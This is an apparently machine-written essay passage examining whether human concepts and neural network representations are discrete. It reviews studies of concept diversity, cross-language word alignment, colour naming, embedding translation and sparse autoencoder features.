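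For people, the test should use typical examples and avoid borderline ones. Suppose 200 adults who have lived through many winters in the same town each look at a long series of samples that runs evenly from dry snow to meltwater. They pick the most typical slush, then do the same again a week later. If slush is a discrete concept, their picks should cluster at one point, or at a few points if some people divide slush more finely. If each person picked nearly the same sample both times, but different people's picks were spread evenly over most of the series, that would count against the claim. Carelessness couldn't explain such consistent picks, and lack of experience would be an unlikely explanation after so many winters.

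A defender could still reply that slush was never a natural abstraction. To rule out that reply, defenders would have to say in advance which concepts they expect to be natural and how closely people's picks should cluster. "Tree" and "snow" would be fair choices, since Wentworth used both as examples.

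## Do people who use the same word have the same concept?

Psychologists have looked for clusters in people's concepts of animals and politicians, and other researchers have compared the meanings of everyday words across dozens of languages. They have found plenty of disagreement, but it is often hard to tell whether a concept comes in separate versions or varies smoothly from person to person.

### Is a finch more like a whale or a penguin?

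In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,799 people in the United States and asked half of them about ten animals and half about ten American politicians. Each person had one target, such as "finch", and compared it with every pair of the other nine animals. A typical question was whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. Each of the 36 pairs came up twice so that the researchers could check how consistent people were. About 90 people judged each target.

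People gave the same answer both times for 88% of the pairs, so they weren't guessing. But they often disagreed with each other. The paper puts agreement between people at 50% on average, and as low as 33% for one concept. These figures can't be simple rates of matching answers, because with only two possible answers, two people will match about half the time even when opinion is evenly split. That makes it hard to know how much disagreement they represent.

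The researchers then used a statistical model to sort the people who had judged each target into groups. In the model, everyone in a group has the same probability of giving each answer, so their answers differ only by chance. The model adds a group only if this makes people's answers sufficiently easier to predict. The researchers found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician.

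To estimate how many groups exist in the wider population, Marti and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to work out how many species a survey has missed. If many species turn up only once, there are probably others that didn't turn up at all. When f₁ groups have one member and f₂ groups have two, the basic formula adds about

f₁² / (2f₂)

unseen groups. For example, six groups with one member and three with two would suggest another six. The paper concludes that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty versions.

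Counting groups can exaggerate how much people differ, because most people might be in one group. The chance that two random people are in the same group ranged from 14% to 70% for the animals, and from 13% to 33% for the politicians. At 14%, people are as divided as they would be in seven equal groups. At 70%, more than four-fifths of them could be in a single group. The paper says that most people we meet won't share our concept, but that is true only for the politicians and some of the animals.

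In a second experiment, 1,000 people said whether each of 105 adjectives applied to an animal or a politician. The model found 6 to 11 groups for the animals and 6 to 16 for the politicians, much as before. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and don't have feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have disagreed about what "graceful" means.

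People who differ in these ways may still call the same animals "seals". Two people can also know the same facts about animals but compare them differently. Someone who compares them by ancestry will say that a penguin is more like a finch than like a dolphin, while someone who compares them by size might not care much about ancestry. Whether concepts are discrete also depends on the gap between them, for example between the concepts of a finch and a robin. The model couldn't measure this gap because it analysed each word separately.

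### Would a continuum look like clusters?

The model assigns every person to a group, so it will produce groups even if people vary smoothly. Suppose 90 people differ only in how much weight they give to habitat rather than ancestry, and are spread evenly from no weight to full weight. Each of the 36 questions has a threshold along this range. People above it choose one animal and people below it choose the other, apart from occasional slips that reduce their consistency to 88%.

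There are no gaps between these people, but putting them all in one group would mean treating their disagreements as chance, even though people at opposite ends consistently give opposite answers to nearly every question. By a rough calculation using the paper's settings, the model would do best with three or four groups, so finding several groups is not evidence of gaps. The model found more groups for real animals, between 5 and 13, so people must differ in more complicated ways than in this example.

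Marti and colleagues also plotted the participants on a map, using a separate method that puts people with similar answers close together. Members of the same group mostly appeared near each other, but they would also do so if concepts varied along a continuum. A better test would be to count the people who fit two groups almost equally well. There should be few of them if concepts come in separate versions, whereas on a continuum the borders between groups should be as crowded as the centres.

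Some differences between people are clearly smooth. Marti and colleagues cite a 1973 study in which the linguist William Labov found that people draw the line between cups and bowls at different combinations of height and width. They disagreed more about unusual objects than about typical ones, which is consistent with Wentworth's claim.

### Disagreements that people don't notice

For each question, Marti and colleagues also asked participants how many people out of 100 would give the same answer. The average guess was about two-thirds, whether the true figure was close to zero or as high as 80%. People raised their guesses only for questions where almost everyone agreed. Someone who gave a very rare answer would therefore usually believe that most people shared it.

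People who don't notice such differences can keep talking without trouble, so successful communication is weak evidence that they share concepts. *Avoiding Conflict* likewise argues that speakers can coordinate without agreeing on concepts.

Other evidence suggests that people agree quite closely. *Mining a Crowdsourced Dictionary to Understand Consistency and Preference in Word Meanings* (Johns, 2019) analysed definitions that members of the public had written for an online dictionary. Different people's definitions were largely consistent, even for rarely used words. Users also rejected definitions that didn't fit their own idea of a word, which makes the dictionary more consistent but also gives people a reason to adopt the usual meaning. People could also write similar definitions and still disagree about whether a finch is like a whale.

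A person's own use of a word also varies. According to *Centroid analysis*, Johns compared the writing of 500 Reddit users and found that word meanings differed between people, and also within one person's writing on different topics. If Alice writes mostly about cooking and Bob about keeping pets, they will use "chicken" differently even if they have the same concepts of the bird and the meat.

*Mind Melds* reports that verbal labels make people's representations more alike. For example, if colour names lead people to put the blues together and the reds together, their arrangements of colours by similarity will be more alike. The agreement that researchers measure between speakers of one language may therefore come partly from the language as well as from the world.

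### The same words in 41 languages

Speakers of unrelated languages are less likely to have learned their concepts from each other. *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020) compared the words for 1,010 concepts in 41 languages from ten language families. The researchers applied an algorithm to Wikipedia articles in each language to give every word a position in a space where words that appear in similar contexts are close together.

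To compare a word with its translation, Thompson and colleagues found the word's nearest neighbours and checked whether the neighbours' translations were equally near the word's translation. For example, the closest neighbours of "beautiful" in English are "colourful", "love" and "delicate", with similarities of 0.55, 0.53 and 0.51. The French translations of these words have similarities of 0.22, 0.32 and 0.20 to "beau". For these three neighbours alone, the correlation between the two sets of similarities is about 0.16. They repeated the calculation from the other language and called the average of the two correlations the word's "alignment".

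Even two different collections of English text didn't align perfectly with each other. Their average alignment was 0.53. The table gives some of the averages across languages.

| Words | Alignment |
|---|---|
| Numbers, units of time and close relatives | 0.49 to 0.84 |
| "Food" | 0.42 |
| "Wind" | 0.38 |
| "Dog" | 0.37 |
| "Sad" | 0.32 |
| "Water" | 0.28 |
| "Move" | 0.14 |
| "Feather", "branch" | 0.12 |

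Thompson and colleagues found no reliable link between how concrete a word is and how well its meaning aligns across languages. If people's concepts come from the structure of the physical world, we might have expected words for physical things to align best, since feathers, for instance, are much the same everywhere. Thompson and colleagues suggest alignment is high when the words in a domain constrain each other tightly. For example, once people count in tens, "five" and "ten" have the same relationship in any language, and words for close relatives differ along only a few dimensions, such as sex and generation.

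Numbers and relatives are also among the most clearly discrete concepts, because no whole number lies between five and six, and nobody is partly someone's aunt. The results fit the idea that discrete concepts are easier to share. But a counting system is a human invention, so the results give less support to the idea that people share concepts because the natural world is already divided up.

The score for "branch" could be low even if people agree about which parts of a tree are branches, because English speakers also use the word for bank offices and fields of science. *Shared structure of fundamental human experience revealed by polysemy network* reports that words for water in different languages can also mean rain, a lake or soup, and that in Germanic and Romance languages they can mean tears or sweat. The alignment algorithm gives each word a single position, which blends all its senses.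 Suppose a word and its translation have the same two senses, but the word means part of a tree in 70% of its uses and the translation does in 50%. Their positions will differ slightly, as if the concept had shifted.

The alignment scores are also a rough guide to how well individual words match. When people rated how similar 201 Dutch words were to their English translations, their ratings correlated only 0.33 with alignment, which accounts for about 11% of the variation. The correlation rose to 0.60 when the researchers averaged over domains such as animals or body parts.

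Languages aligned better when their speakers lived closer together or had more similar cultures, as measured by 92 traits unrelated to language. Culture, history and geography together explained about 36% of the variation in alignment. A gradual fall in alignment as cultures become less similar looks more like smooth variation than a few separate versions of each concept. But changes in how often people use each sense of a word could produce the same pattern.

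Later studies also found both common structure and local variation. *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (Lewis et al., 2023) compared Wikipedia articles in 35 languages, and English essays by 38,500 speakers of those languages. The relationships between words within a domain varied less across languages than the relationships between domains. For example, "horse" might be closer in meaning to "donkey" than to "duck" in two languages that differ in how closely animal words are related to food words. The study also found that concrete meanings vary less than abstract ones, so the evidence about physical things is mixed.

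*Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate* used text from 53 languages and ratings from speakers of eight. It found that languages share the main dimensions of word meaning, but that where meanings fall along those dimensions varies with the climate. This is smooth variation within a shared framework, much as two countries could use the same temperature scale but disagree about what counts as hot.

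### Where people divide the colours

Colour is a hard case for discreteness because the spectrum is continuous, with no gap between green and blue. If categories need gaps, different languages should divide colours in very different places.

For the World Color Survey, native speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialized societies named 330 coloured chips. *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) used these answers, along with similar data for English, to test whether colour vocabularies are efficient. In its model, a speaker who sees a chip has a slightly fuzzy idea of its colour, spread over neighbouring shades. She says a word, and the listener works out which shades she probably has in mind.

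A vocabulary's complexity is the number of bits that a word carries about the speaker's idea. Its accuracy is the number of bits that the word gives the listener about the colour itself. An efficient vocabulary minimizes

complexity − β × accuracy

where β is the importance of accuracy. A word can't tell the listener more about the colour than it carries about the speaker's idea, so when β is 1 or less, the best vocabulary has one word for everything. As β grows without limit, every chip gets its own word.

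All the languages were close to the theoretical limit, with values of β only slightly above 1. To test whether any reasonable vocabulary would do as well, the researchers rotated each language's categories together around the colour wheel to 39 other positions. For 93% of the languages, the real version was more efficient than all 39 alternatives. If position made no difference, this would happen for only about one language in 40.

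The colour chips are unevenly spaced in the standard model of human colour perception, so some ways of dividing them work better than others, even without gaps between them. If they were spread evenly over a disc, every cut through the centre would be equally good. The unevenness depends partly on human eyes, so other divisions might work better for a mind with different colour vision.

The categories also have soft edges, in both the model and the data. Naming every turquoise chip consistently would take more bits than the added precision justifies. But Zaslavsky and colleagues averaged the answers of all the speakers of a language, so the data can't show how each speaker would answer. Suppose half the answers for a turquoise chip are "green" and half are "blue". Every speaker might be equally unsure, in which case they could all have the same concepts. Or half of them might always say "green"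 and half always say "blue", because their categories have slightly different boundaries.

The vocabularies may have become efficient gradually. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) attributes their efficiency to people learning colour words from one another and using them to communicate. If so, a community could arrive at good divisions that no individual would have found alone.

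### How a new colour word appears

The anthropologist Brent Berlin and the linguist Paul Kay proposed in 1969 that languages add colour words in a fixed order, starting with dark and light, then red, then green and yellow, then blue. Other researchers have argued that new categories emerge gradually, among colours that people previously had no consistent name for. These accounts seem to conflict, since one describes separate stages and the other continuous change.

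In *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) describe how the best vocabulary changes as β increases. The number of distinguishable categories stays the same over some ranges of β and changes at certain values. They call each such change a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing at a particular temperature.

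A simple example shows what happens at one of these points. Suppose there are only two colours, equally common, and a speaker who sees one of them thinks there is a 10% chance that it is really the other. Two words become worthwhile only when β is more than

1 / (0.9 − 0.1)² ≈ 1.56

Just above this value, the best vocabulary has two words, but speakers use them almost interchangeably. As β rises, they become more consistent.

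| Importance of accuracy (β) | How often speakers use the better-fitting word |
|---|---|
| 1.56 or less | 50%, so one word would do just as well |
| 1.57 | 60% |
| 1.62 | 75% |
| 1.81 | 90% |
| 2.03 | 95% |

The number of useful words goes from one to two at an exact value of β, but the difference between the two words' meanings starts at zero and grows smoothly. Two communities with slightly different values of β would have slightly different concepts of the two colours, and a third community could fall anywhere between them. Efficiency can therefore explain why languages have few colour categories, but it doesn't make those categories discrete in Wentworth's sense.

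*Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) applied the same model to names for animals and manufactured objects. A sequence of efficient animal vocabularies reproduced parts of the order in which languages seem to add animal names. Animals fall into much clearer clusters than colours do, since most people have never come across anything halfway between a fish and a bird. If the same principle works for both animals and colours, we can't conclude from an efficient vocabulary that the things it names have gaps between them.

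### Matching two sets of concepts without examples

Alice and Bob could have the same concepts without having any words in common. In principle, they could discover this by comparing the similarities among Alice's concepts with the similarities among Bob's. Suppose Alice's concepts of a robin and a sparrow have a similarity of 0.9, her sparrow and whale 0.3, and her robin and whale 0.2. Bob has three concepts, A, B and C, and nobody knows what they refer to. A and C have a similarity of 0.85, A and B 0.3, and B and C 0.15.

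Bob's A and C are the most similar pair, so they are probably the robin and the sparrow, which makes B the whale. Alice's whale is more like her sparrow than her robin, and Bob's B is more like A than C. So we can infer, without either of them pointing at a bird, that A is probably the sparrow and C the robin.

In *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, Roads and Love (2019) tested whether real concepts have distinctive enough patterns of similarity for this to work. They built one set of concepts from a huge collection of text, another from records of what appears together in about 9 million images, and a third from the sounds in about 2 million short video clips. They then tried many ways of pairing the concepts in one set with those in another, and scored each way by how well the similarities between concepts in the first set correlated with the similarities between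 their partners in the second.

Pairings that matched more concepts correctly usually scored higher, especially when there were many concepts to match. The table shows how closely the score tracked accuracy for text and images.

| Number of concepts | Correlation between score and accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.96 |
| 300 | 0.98 |

With more concepts, each one has more relationships that set it apart, whereas learning from labelled examples requires more examples for every additional concept. Adding sound to text and images also helped, raising the average for ten concepts from 0.50 to 0.61 on a scale where 0 means every wrong pairing scores higher than the right one and 1 means none does. Words that children learn early were easier to match than random ones, at 0.65 compared with 0.53 for the smallest sets.

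Roads and Love showed that the information needed to match concepts exists, but not how a learner could find the best match. Ten concepts can be matched with ten others in about 3.6 million ways, and for 300 concepts the number of ways has 615 digits. Small mistakes are also hard to detect. Swapping two similar concepts, such as a pear and an apple, lowered the score by an average of 0.16%, compared with 1.31% for swapping concepts from different groups, such as a pear and a violin. Someone using this method might easily learn that a word means some kind of fruit but choose the wrong fruit.

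The test also started with concepts that people had already formed. The image records listed human labels such as "dog", so they showed that dogs have similar relationships to other things in pictures and in text, but they couldn't show that two learners would both form the concept of a dog. Roads and Love got fairly good matches from a network trained on the images' pixels without labels, though they still chose one image to represent each named category.

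Matching by similarity requires irregularities, but not gaps between concepts. You can line up two maps of a ragged coastline even though the coast is continuous. But if 12 hues were spaced evenly round a colour wheel, there would be 24 equally good matches, because turning or reflecting the wheel leaves all the similarities unchanged. Alice's red could match Bob's green, and nobody could tell from their similarity judgements. Real colours are unevenly spaced, which makes some of these matches better than others, so people could identify each other's colour concepts this way even if those concepts form a continuum.

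### Marinated lamb and friendly lamb

A single person's concepts can also be partly discrete and partly continuous. "Lamb" can mean an animal or its meat, and dictionaries list these as separate senses. But each sense also varies slightly with context, as in "roasted lamb" and "marinated lamb". In *Word Meaning Is Both Categorical and Continuous*, Trott and Bergen (2023) tested whether the boundary between senses matters beyond how different the contexts are.

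Participants read pairs of sentences and pressed a key to say whether each made sense. After "They liked the marinated lamb", for example, they might see the same sentence with "roasted" or "friendly" instead of "marinated". The study used 104 words with more than one sense, and 180 people took part in the first experiment. Trott and Bergen took the boundaries between senses from two dictionaries. They measured the difference between contexts with BERT, a language model that represents each use of a word as a point whose position depends on the rest of the sentence.

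How quickly people answered depended on both the distance between two uses of a word and whether they crossed a boundary between senses. Only distance should matter if word meanings are simply positions in a continuous space, and only the boundary should matter if they are like separate dictionary entries. When the sense stayed the same, people judged the second sentence correctly 89.3% of the time and took 1,068 milliseconds on average. When the sense changed, they were right 79.9% of the time and took 1,159 milliseconds. Even within a single sense, people were slower when the two contexts were further apart. A second experiment with 187 people produced the same pattern.

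Trott and Bergen conclude that the mind exaggerates clumps already present in how people use a word. It treats uses of the same sense as more alike than they are, and uses of different senses as less alike, but doesn't erase the variation within each sense. This is close to what "approximately discrete" means, although it applies to the senses of one word in one person's mind, not to the concepts of different people.

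Part of the boundary's apparent effect might come from flaws in BERT's distances. BERT was trained only on text, so its distances may leave out differences in how things look, feel or taste. Suppose two pairs of uses are equally far apart in BERT, but only one pair crosses a dictionary boundary. That pair probably differs more in the ways BERT can't measure. The boundary would then help to predict people's response times even if their minds represented meaning only as a continuous space. Trott and Bergen got similar results with a second language model, but it was also trained only on text.

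The experiments also used the same boundaries for everyone. Two people could both slow down when going from "marinated lamb" to "friendly lamb" but disagree about whether "frozen lamb" belongs with the meat or the animal. To measure such differences, researchers would need to ask each person to sort many uses of a word, then compare the groupings.

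## Do separately trained neural networks form the same distinct concepts?

Psychologists have to infer people's concepts from their answers and reaction times, but researchers can record every number an artificial neural network computes. They can also train several networks separately and compare them. These comparisons help test Wentworth's claim, because he expects trained networks to learn the same abstractions as brains.

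Whether two networks learn the same representations is a separate question from whether those representations are discrete. Two networks could represent colour in exactly the same way, with green shading smoothly into blue, or they could both divide colours sharply but in different places.

### Nearest neighbours in pictures and captions

A network turns each input, such as a picture or a sentence, into a long list of numbers called a representation. Similar inputs usually get similar lists. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they called the "Platonic representation hypothesis". They reported that the more capable a language model is, the more closely the similarities among its representations of captions match those among a vision network's representations of the captioned pictures.

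*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) explains how this was measured, using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, the test takes the ten other pictures closest to it in the vision network and the ten captions closest to its own in the language model. The score is the share of those ten captions that belong to those ten pictures, so three matches give a score of 0.3. Two unrelated networks would score about 0.01.

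A score well above chance can still reflect very rough agreement. Suppose two networks sort the 1,024 items into the same 16 categories of 64, but arrange the items within each category in unrelated ways. Each item's ten neighbours then come from the 63 others in its category, so the expected score is

10 / 63 ≈ 0.16

This is 16 times the chance level, even though the networks match only in grouping a robin with other birds, not in placing it closer to a sparrow than to a penguin. With a million pictures, a robin's ten nearest neighbours would probably all be small birds, so a high score would require much finer agreement. *Back into Plato's Cave* questions the 2024 evidence partly because the set of pictures was small.

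Other similarity measures can give higher scores to deeper or wider networks even when the networks have no more in common, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed. For example, centred kernel alignment, a popular measure, compares the whole pattern of similarities among the inputs. If two networks respond to each of 1,000 inputs with random numbers, they will score about 0.09 when each response has 100 numbers, but about 0.8 when each has 4,000.

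To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues compared each score with the scores they got after shuffling which inputs were paired. Most of the apparent convergence in the overall pattern disappeared. Items that were close neighbours in one network were still close neighbours in others, but the distances between them didn't match.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that this comparison changed both the scale and the kind of similarity being tested. The local measure tested only which items were related, while the global ones also depended on exact distances. When the paper separated the two, it found that networks match in which items they relate even on a large scale, but that the match weakens as the test requires more exact distances. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes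 that the answer depends on the measure and the inputs.

Distances matter for discreteness, because two networks could have a perfect neighbour score whether their representations form tight clumps or an even spread.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that among newer networks, more capable language models still agree better with vision networks, provided the captions are clean and informative. But a language model and a vision network agree much less than two vision networks or two language models do. Even strong agreement might partly reflect human choices, because the networks learn from photographs people chose to take and text people wrote.

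### Translating between models without paired examples

A more demanding test is to translate one model's representations into another's. A text embedding is a list of several hundred numbers that represents the meaning of a passage. Different models' embeddings of the same passage usually look unrelated. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, is often close to 0.

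Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, built a translator called vec2vec that learns without seeing the same passage in both models. They gave it embeddings of a million passages from one model and of a million different passages from the other. It converts both kinds into a shared intermediate form, and training adjusts it to meet three main conditions:

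- A second network, trained to spot translations, can't distinguish them from the target model's real embeddings.
- Translating an embedding and then translating it back gives roughly the original.
- Passages that were similar before translation are still similar afterwards.

This relies on the shape of the whole set, as does Roads and Love's pairing of concepts from text and images. Jha and colleagues then translated new embeddings and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 real embeddings in the target model came from the same passage. For the 20 combinations of models in their main test, it did 82% to 100% of the time.

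In six of the 20 combinations, at least 99% of passages matched without any translation. All six involved models built on BERT, so their similarity may come from that shared origin. But vec2vec also worked between models with different origins, which is strong evidence that their embeddings have a similar shape.

Vec2vec worked much less well on hospital records, which are unlike the questions and encyclopedia passages it was trained on. The table shows results for translating from a model called Granite to one called GTE. The matching method in the second row had an advantage over vec2vec because it was given the full list of target embeddings to choose from.

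| Method and texts | Average cosine similarity to the right embedding | Right passage is nearest | Average rank of the right passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No translation, general passages | 0.01 | 0% | 4,089 |
| Standard matching method, general passages | 0.85 | 0% | 2,680 |
| vec2vec, general passages | 0.87 | 95% | 1.2 |
| vec2vec, hospital records | 0.85 | 8% | 346 |

The last three rows have nearly the same average similarity, but the share of correct matches ranges from almost none to 95%. This can happen when all of a model's embeddings point in roughly the same direction. Suppose any two unrelated passages have a cosine similarity of 0.85 in the target model. A translator that ignored its input and always produced the average direction would then have a similarity to the right answer of

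√0.85 ≈ 0.92

A method that can't tell any two passages apart could still score higher than vec2vec on average similarity. So a high average similarity between two networks doesn't show that they distinguish the same things, let alone that they share distinct concepts.

Matching individual passages is better evidence, but it still doesn't show that the concepts are discrete. If two models both arranged texts along a continuum from formal to casual, a translator could match every text even though no gap separated the formal texts from the casual ones. Wentworth and Lorell's conditions for guaranteed translation apply to particular latent variables, whereas vec2vec translates whole embeddings without identifying any concepts inside them.

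### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

To find out whether networks have separate concepts, researchers need to divide up a network's activity. The obvious units are its individual neurons, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers instead use a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that they train on the activity of the first. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe the method, which works roughly as follows:

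1. Run a large amount of text through a language model and record the activity at one layer for each word or piece of a word. In GPT-2 Small, an early language model, this is a list of 768 numbers.
2. Choose how many features to look for, often tens of thousands.
3. For each feature, calculate a weighted sum of the recorded numbers. This gives the feature's strength. Set most of the strengths to zero, for example by keeping only the 64 largest.
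4. Give each feature a direction, which is another list of 768 numbers. Multiply each direction by the feature's strength and add up the results to reconstruct the original activity.
5. Measure the error in the reconstruction and adjust all the weights and directions slightly to reduce it. Repeat this for millions of pieces of text.
6. Look at the text that activates each feature most strongly to work out what it represents.

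In symbols, if x is the recorded activity, fᵢ is the strength of feature i and dᵢ is its direction, the reconstruction is

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a fixed starting point. Training minimizes the squared distance between x and x̂. Some versions don't limit the number of active features directly, but add a penalty that grows with their strengths.

A trained autoencoder might have one feature for percentage signs and another for adverbs such as "often" and "sometimes". The method always produces a numbered list of features, whether or not the network's concepts are discrete, just as the statistical model that Marti and colleagues used for human concepts always sorts people into groups. The list is evidence of discrete concepts only if it doesn't depend too much on the researchers' choices.

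### Features that split and combine

One such choice is the number of features. In a larger autoencoder, a broad feature often splits into narrower ones. In one case, a feature for base64 text, which encodes computer files as letters and digits, split into three, including one for digits and one for letters.

Splitting alone is compatible with Wentworth's view, because concepts can be discrete at several levels of detail, as with kinds of snow. But Leask and colleagues tested the stronger claim that autoencoders find "canonical" units, meaning a unique and complete list of units that can't be divided further.

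Researchers trained eight autoencoders on GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and moved features from larger ones into smaller ones. If adding a feature improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstructions, it supplied missing information. If it made them worse, the smaller autoencoder already had something similar, and the same information was being added twice. The smallest autoencoder's set of features was incomplete, because the one with 1,536 features had 657 with no close counterpart in it, including a feature for the phrase "make sure".

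Larger autoencoders also combine features. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, a small autoencoder could use six features, with "blue" and "square" both active for a blue square. A larger one could use nine, one for each combination, so only "blue square" would be active. Both describe the coloured shapes perfectly, but training favours the second because it needs only one active feature for each coloured shape instead of two.

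To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained another autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features. It described each direction using an average of about four simpler features. For instance, it broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into features for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. These descriptions were only approximate, accounting for 55% of the variation in the directions.

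A feature can have parts and still correspond to a natural abstraction. People have a concept of Einstein even though they can describe him as a famous German scientist. The blue square is a harder case, because nothing in the network's activity favours the list of six over the list of nine. The autoencoder's size and its limit on active features determine which list it learns. Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose a size to suit their task. They studied only two language models and didn't test the largest autoencoders, so there may be better ways to find canonical units.

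### One network, different starting points

A number called a seed determines the random weights from which training starts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same network, with the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They then matched the features of the two autoencoders as closely as possible and counted a feature as shared if its cosine similarity to its match was at least 0.7.

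Autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, shared only 30% of their roughly 131,000 features. Those trained on Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, shared 42% of about 33,000 features. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one still had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features had clear meanings, so a feature can be easy to interpret without being reproducible.

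Each comparison involved only one network, so the differences must come from the autoencoders and don't show that networks have different concepts. Older autoencoders that penalize strong features agreed more often than newer ones that keep a fixed number of features active.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. Using a slightly looser matching rule, they found that about 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, while 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing the features that rarely reappeared worsened the network's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

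The unstable features were not simply noise. Different autoencoders tended to use the same region of the network's activity but describe it with different directions. To see how this could happen, suppose one autoencoder has three features that point along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and another has these:

- (2/3, 2/3, −1/3)
- (2/3, −1/3, 2/3)
- (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3)

Each set spans the whole space, so the two sets hold the same information in different forms, as with the mind that tracked two blends of a gear's speed and temperature. But the cosine similarity between a feature in one set and its closest match in the other is 2/3, or about 0.67, so none of the three features would count as shared.

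Gerasimov and colleagues also created artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Their autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly every time, but features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of cases. Autoencoders can therefore disagree even when there is a correct list of features, which makes disagreement between seeds weaker evidence against discreteness.

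Stable features seem to reflect something the network has learned. When the researchers repeated the process on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stability disappeared, though automatic methods still produced convincing descriptions for many of the random network's features. A feature that reappears in 96 autoencoders trained on GPT-2 might not exist in any other network.

### Curves instead of separate directions

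Some concepts don't fit the idea of one direction per feature. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months in separate circles, each in calendar order. Two models used these circles to solve problems such as which day comes two days after Monday.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found more examples in Llama 3.1 8B. Temperatures, ages and years lie along smooth curves, and colours form a curved surface with hue arranged in a circle. When the researchers moved the network's activity gradually from one point to another, its answers also changed gradually.

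Autoencoders cut these curves into pieces. When a curve represents years, some features respond to a particular decade, while others respond to the final digit and so activate once every ten years. Together they cover the curve, but no single feature represents "year". Different autoencoders can cut the same curve in different places, which may be another reason why seeds matter.

This is the same problem as in the palette objection, which concerned the colours of a dog's fur. If features divide up a continuous curve, finding thousands of them is no evidence either way about whether the network's concepts are discrete.

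However, a continuous quantity can still be distinct from other quantities, so a curve isn't necessarily evidence against discreteness. Bhalla and colleagues found some support for this. Using only which features tend to be active together and which exclude one another, without any labels, they separated the features for temperature, colour and political bias into different groups. Wentworth could therefore argue that the network has a discrete set of quantities, each with a continuous range of values. This argument helps less with words like "warm" and "green", which name stretches of a curve.

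### Seven days or a continuous week?

A smooth curve can also make separate concepts look continuous. Researchers usually find a circle of weekdays by averaging the network's activity for each day and drawing a curve through the seven averages. The part of the curve between Monday and Tuesday might correspond to something, such as late Monday evening, or it might only be a line drawn between two averages.

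Engels and colleagues thought it represented time, because phrases such as "early morning" shifted a day slightly towards the one before. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times shifted a day by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size.

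They then gave the network sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and changed its activity directly. Moving the activity halfway to the next day along the circle changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large change off the circle shifted the prediction by one to two hours. The network represented the time of day, but not as positions between the days on the circle.

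Those spaces don't seem to represent uncertainty about the day either. When a sentence said that a flight usually left on Monday and sometimes on Tuesday, the activity mostly stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the circle.

Gupta and colleagues also moved the activity around the circle in equal steps at an early layer and measured the effect on later layers. The later layers changed little near each day, then changed a lot at once on the way to the next. Three separately trained models showed this stepped pattern. An earlier study found smooth changes, but it moved the activity at a layer close to the output, where the remaining layers can do little to sharpen the differences.

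Finally, they looked at 32,799 excerpts from web pages that ended with the name of a day. The surrounding text moved all seven days together by a similar amount. After they subtracted this shared movement, the scatter around each day was 0.23 times the circle's radius. Neighbouring days were 0.90 times the radius apart, or about four times the scatter. Testing Wentworth's claim requires this kind of comparison, although here the scatter is between contexts in one network rather than between different minds.

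Weekdays are an easy case, because there are only seven and each has a name. Weeks are also a human convention, so networks must have learned them from people. The names explain part of the stepped pattern, which weakened when Gupta and colleagues left the day names out of their output measurements. They didn't test colour or any other quantity that varies continuously. Bhalla and colleagues had found smooth changes between Wednesday and Thursday as well as along their other curves, so a similar test at an earlier layer might also reveal steps in colour or temperature. If it did, researchers could then check whether different networks have those steps in the same places.
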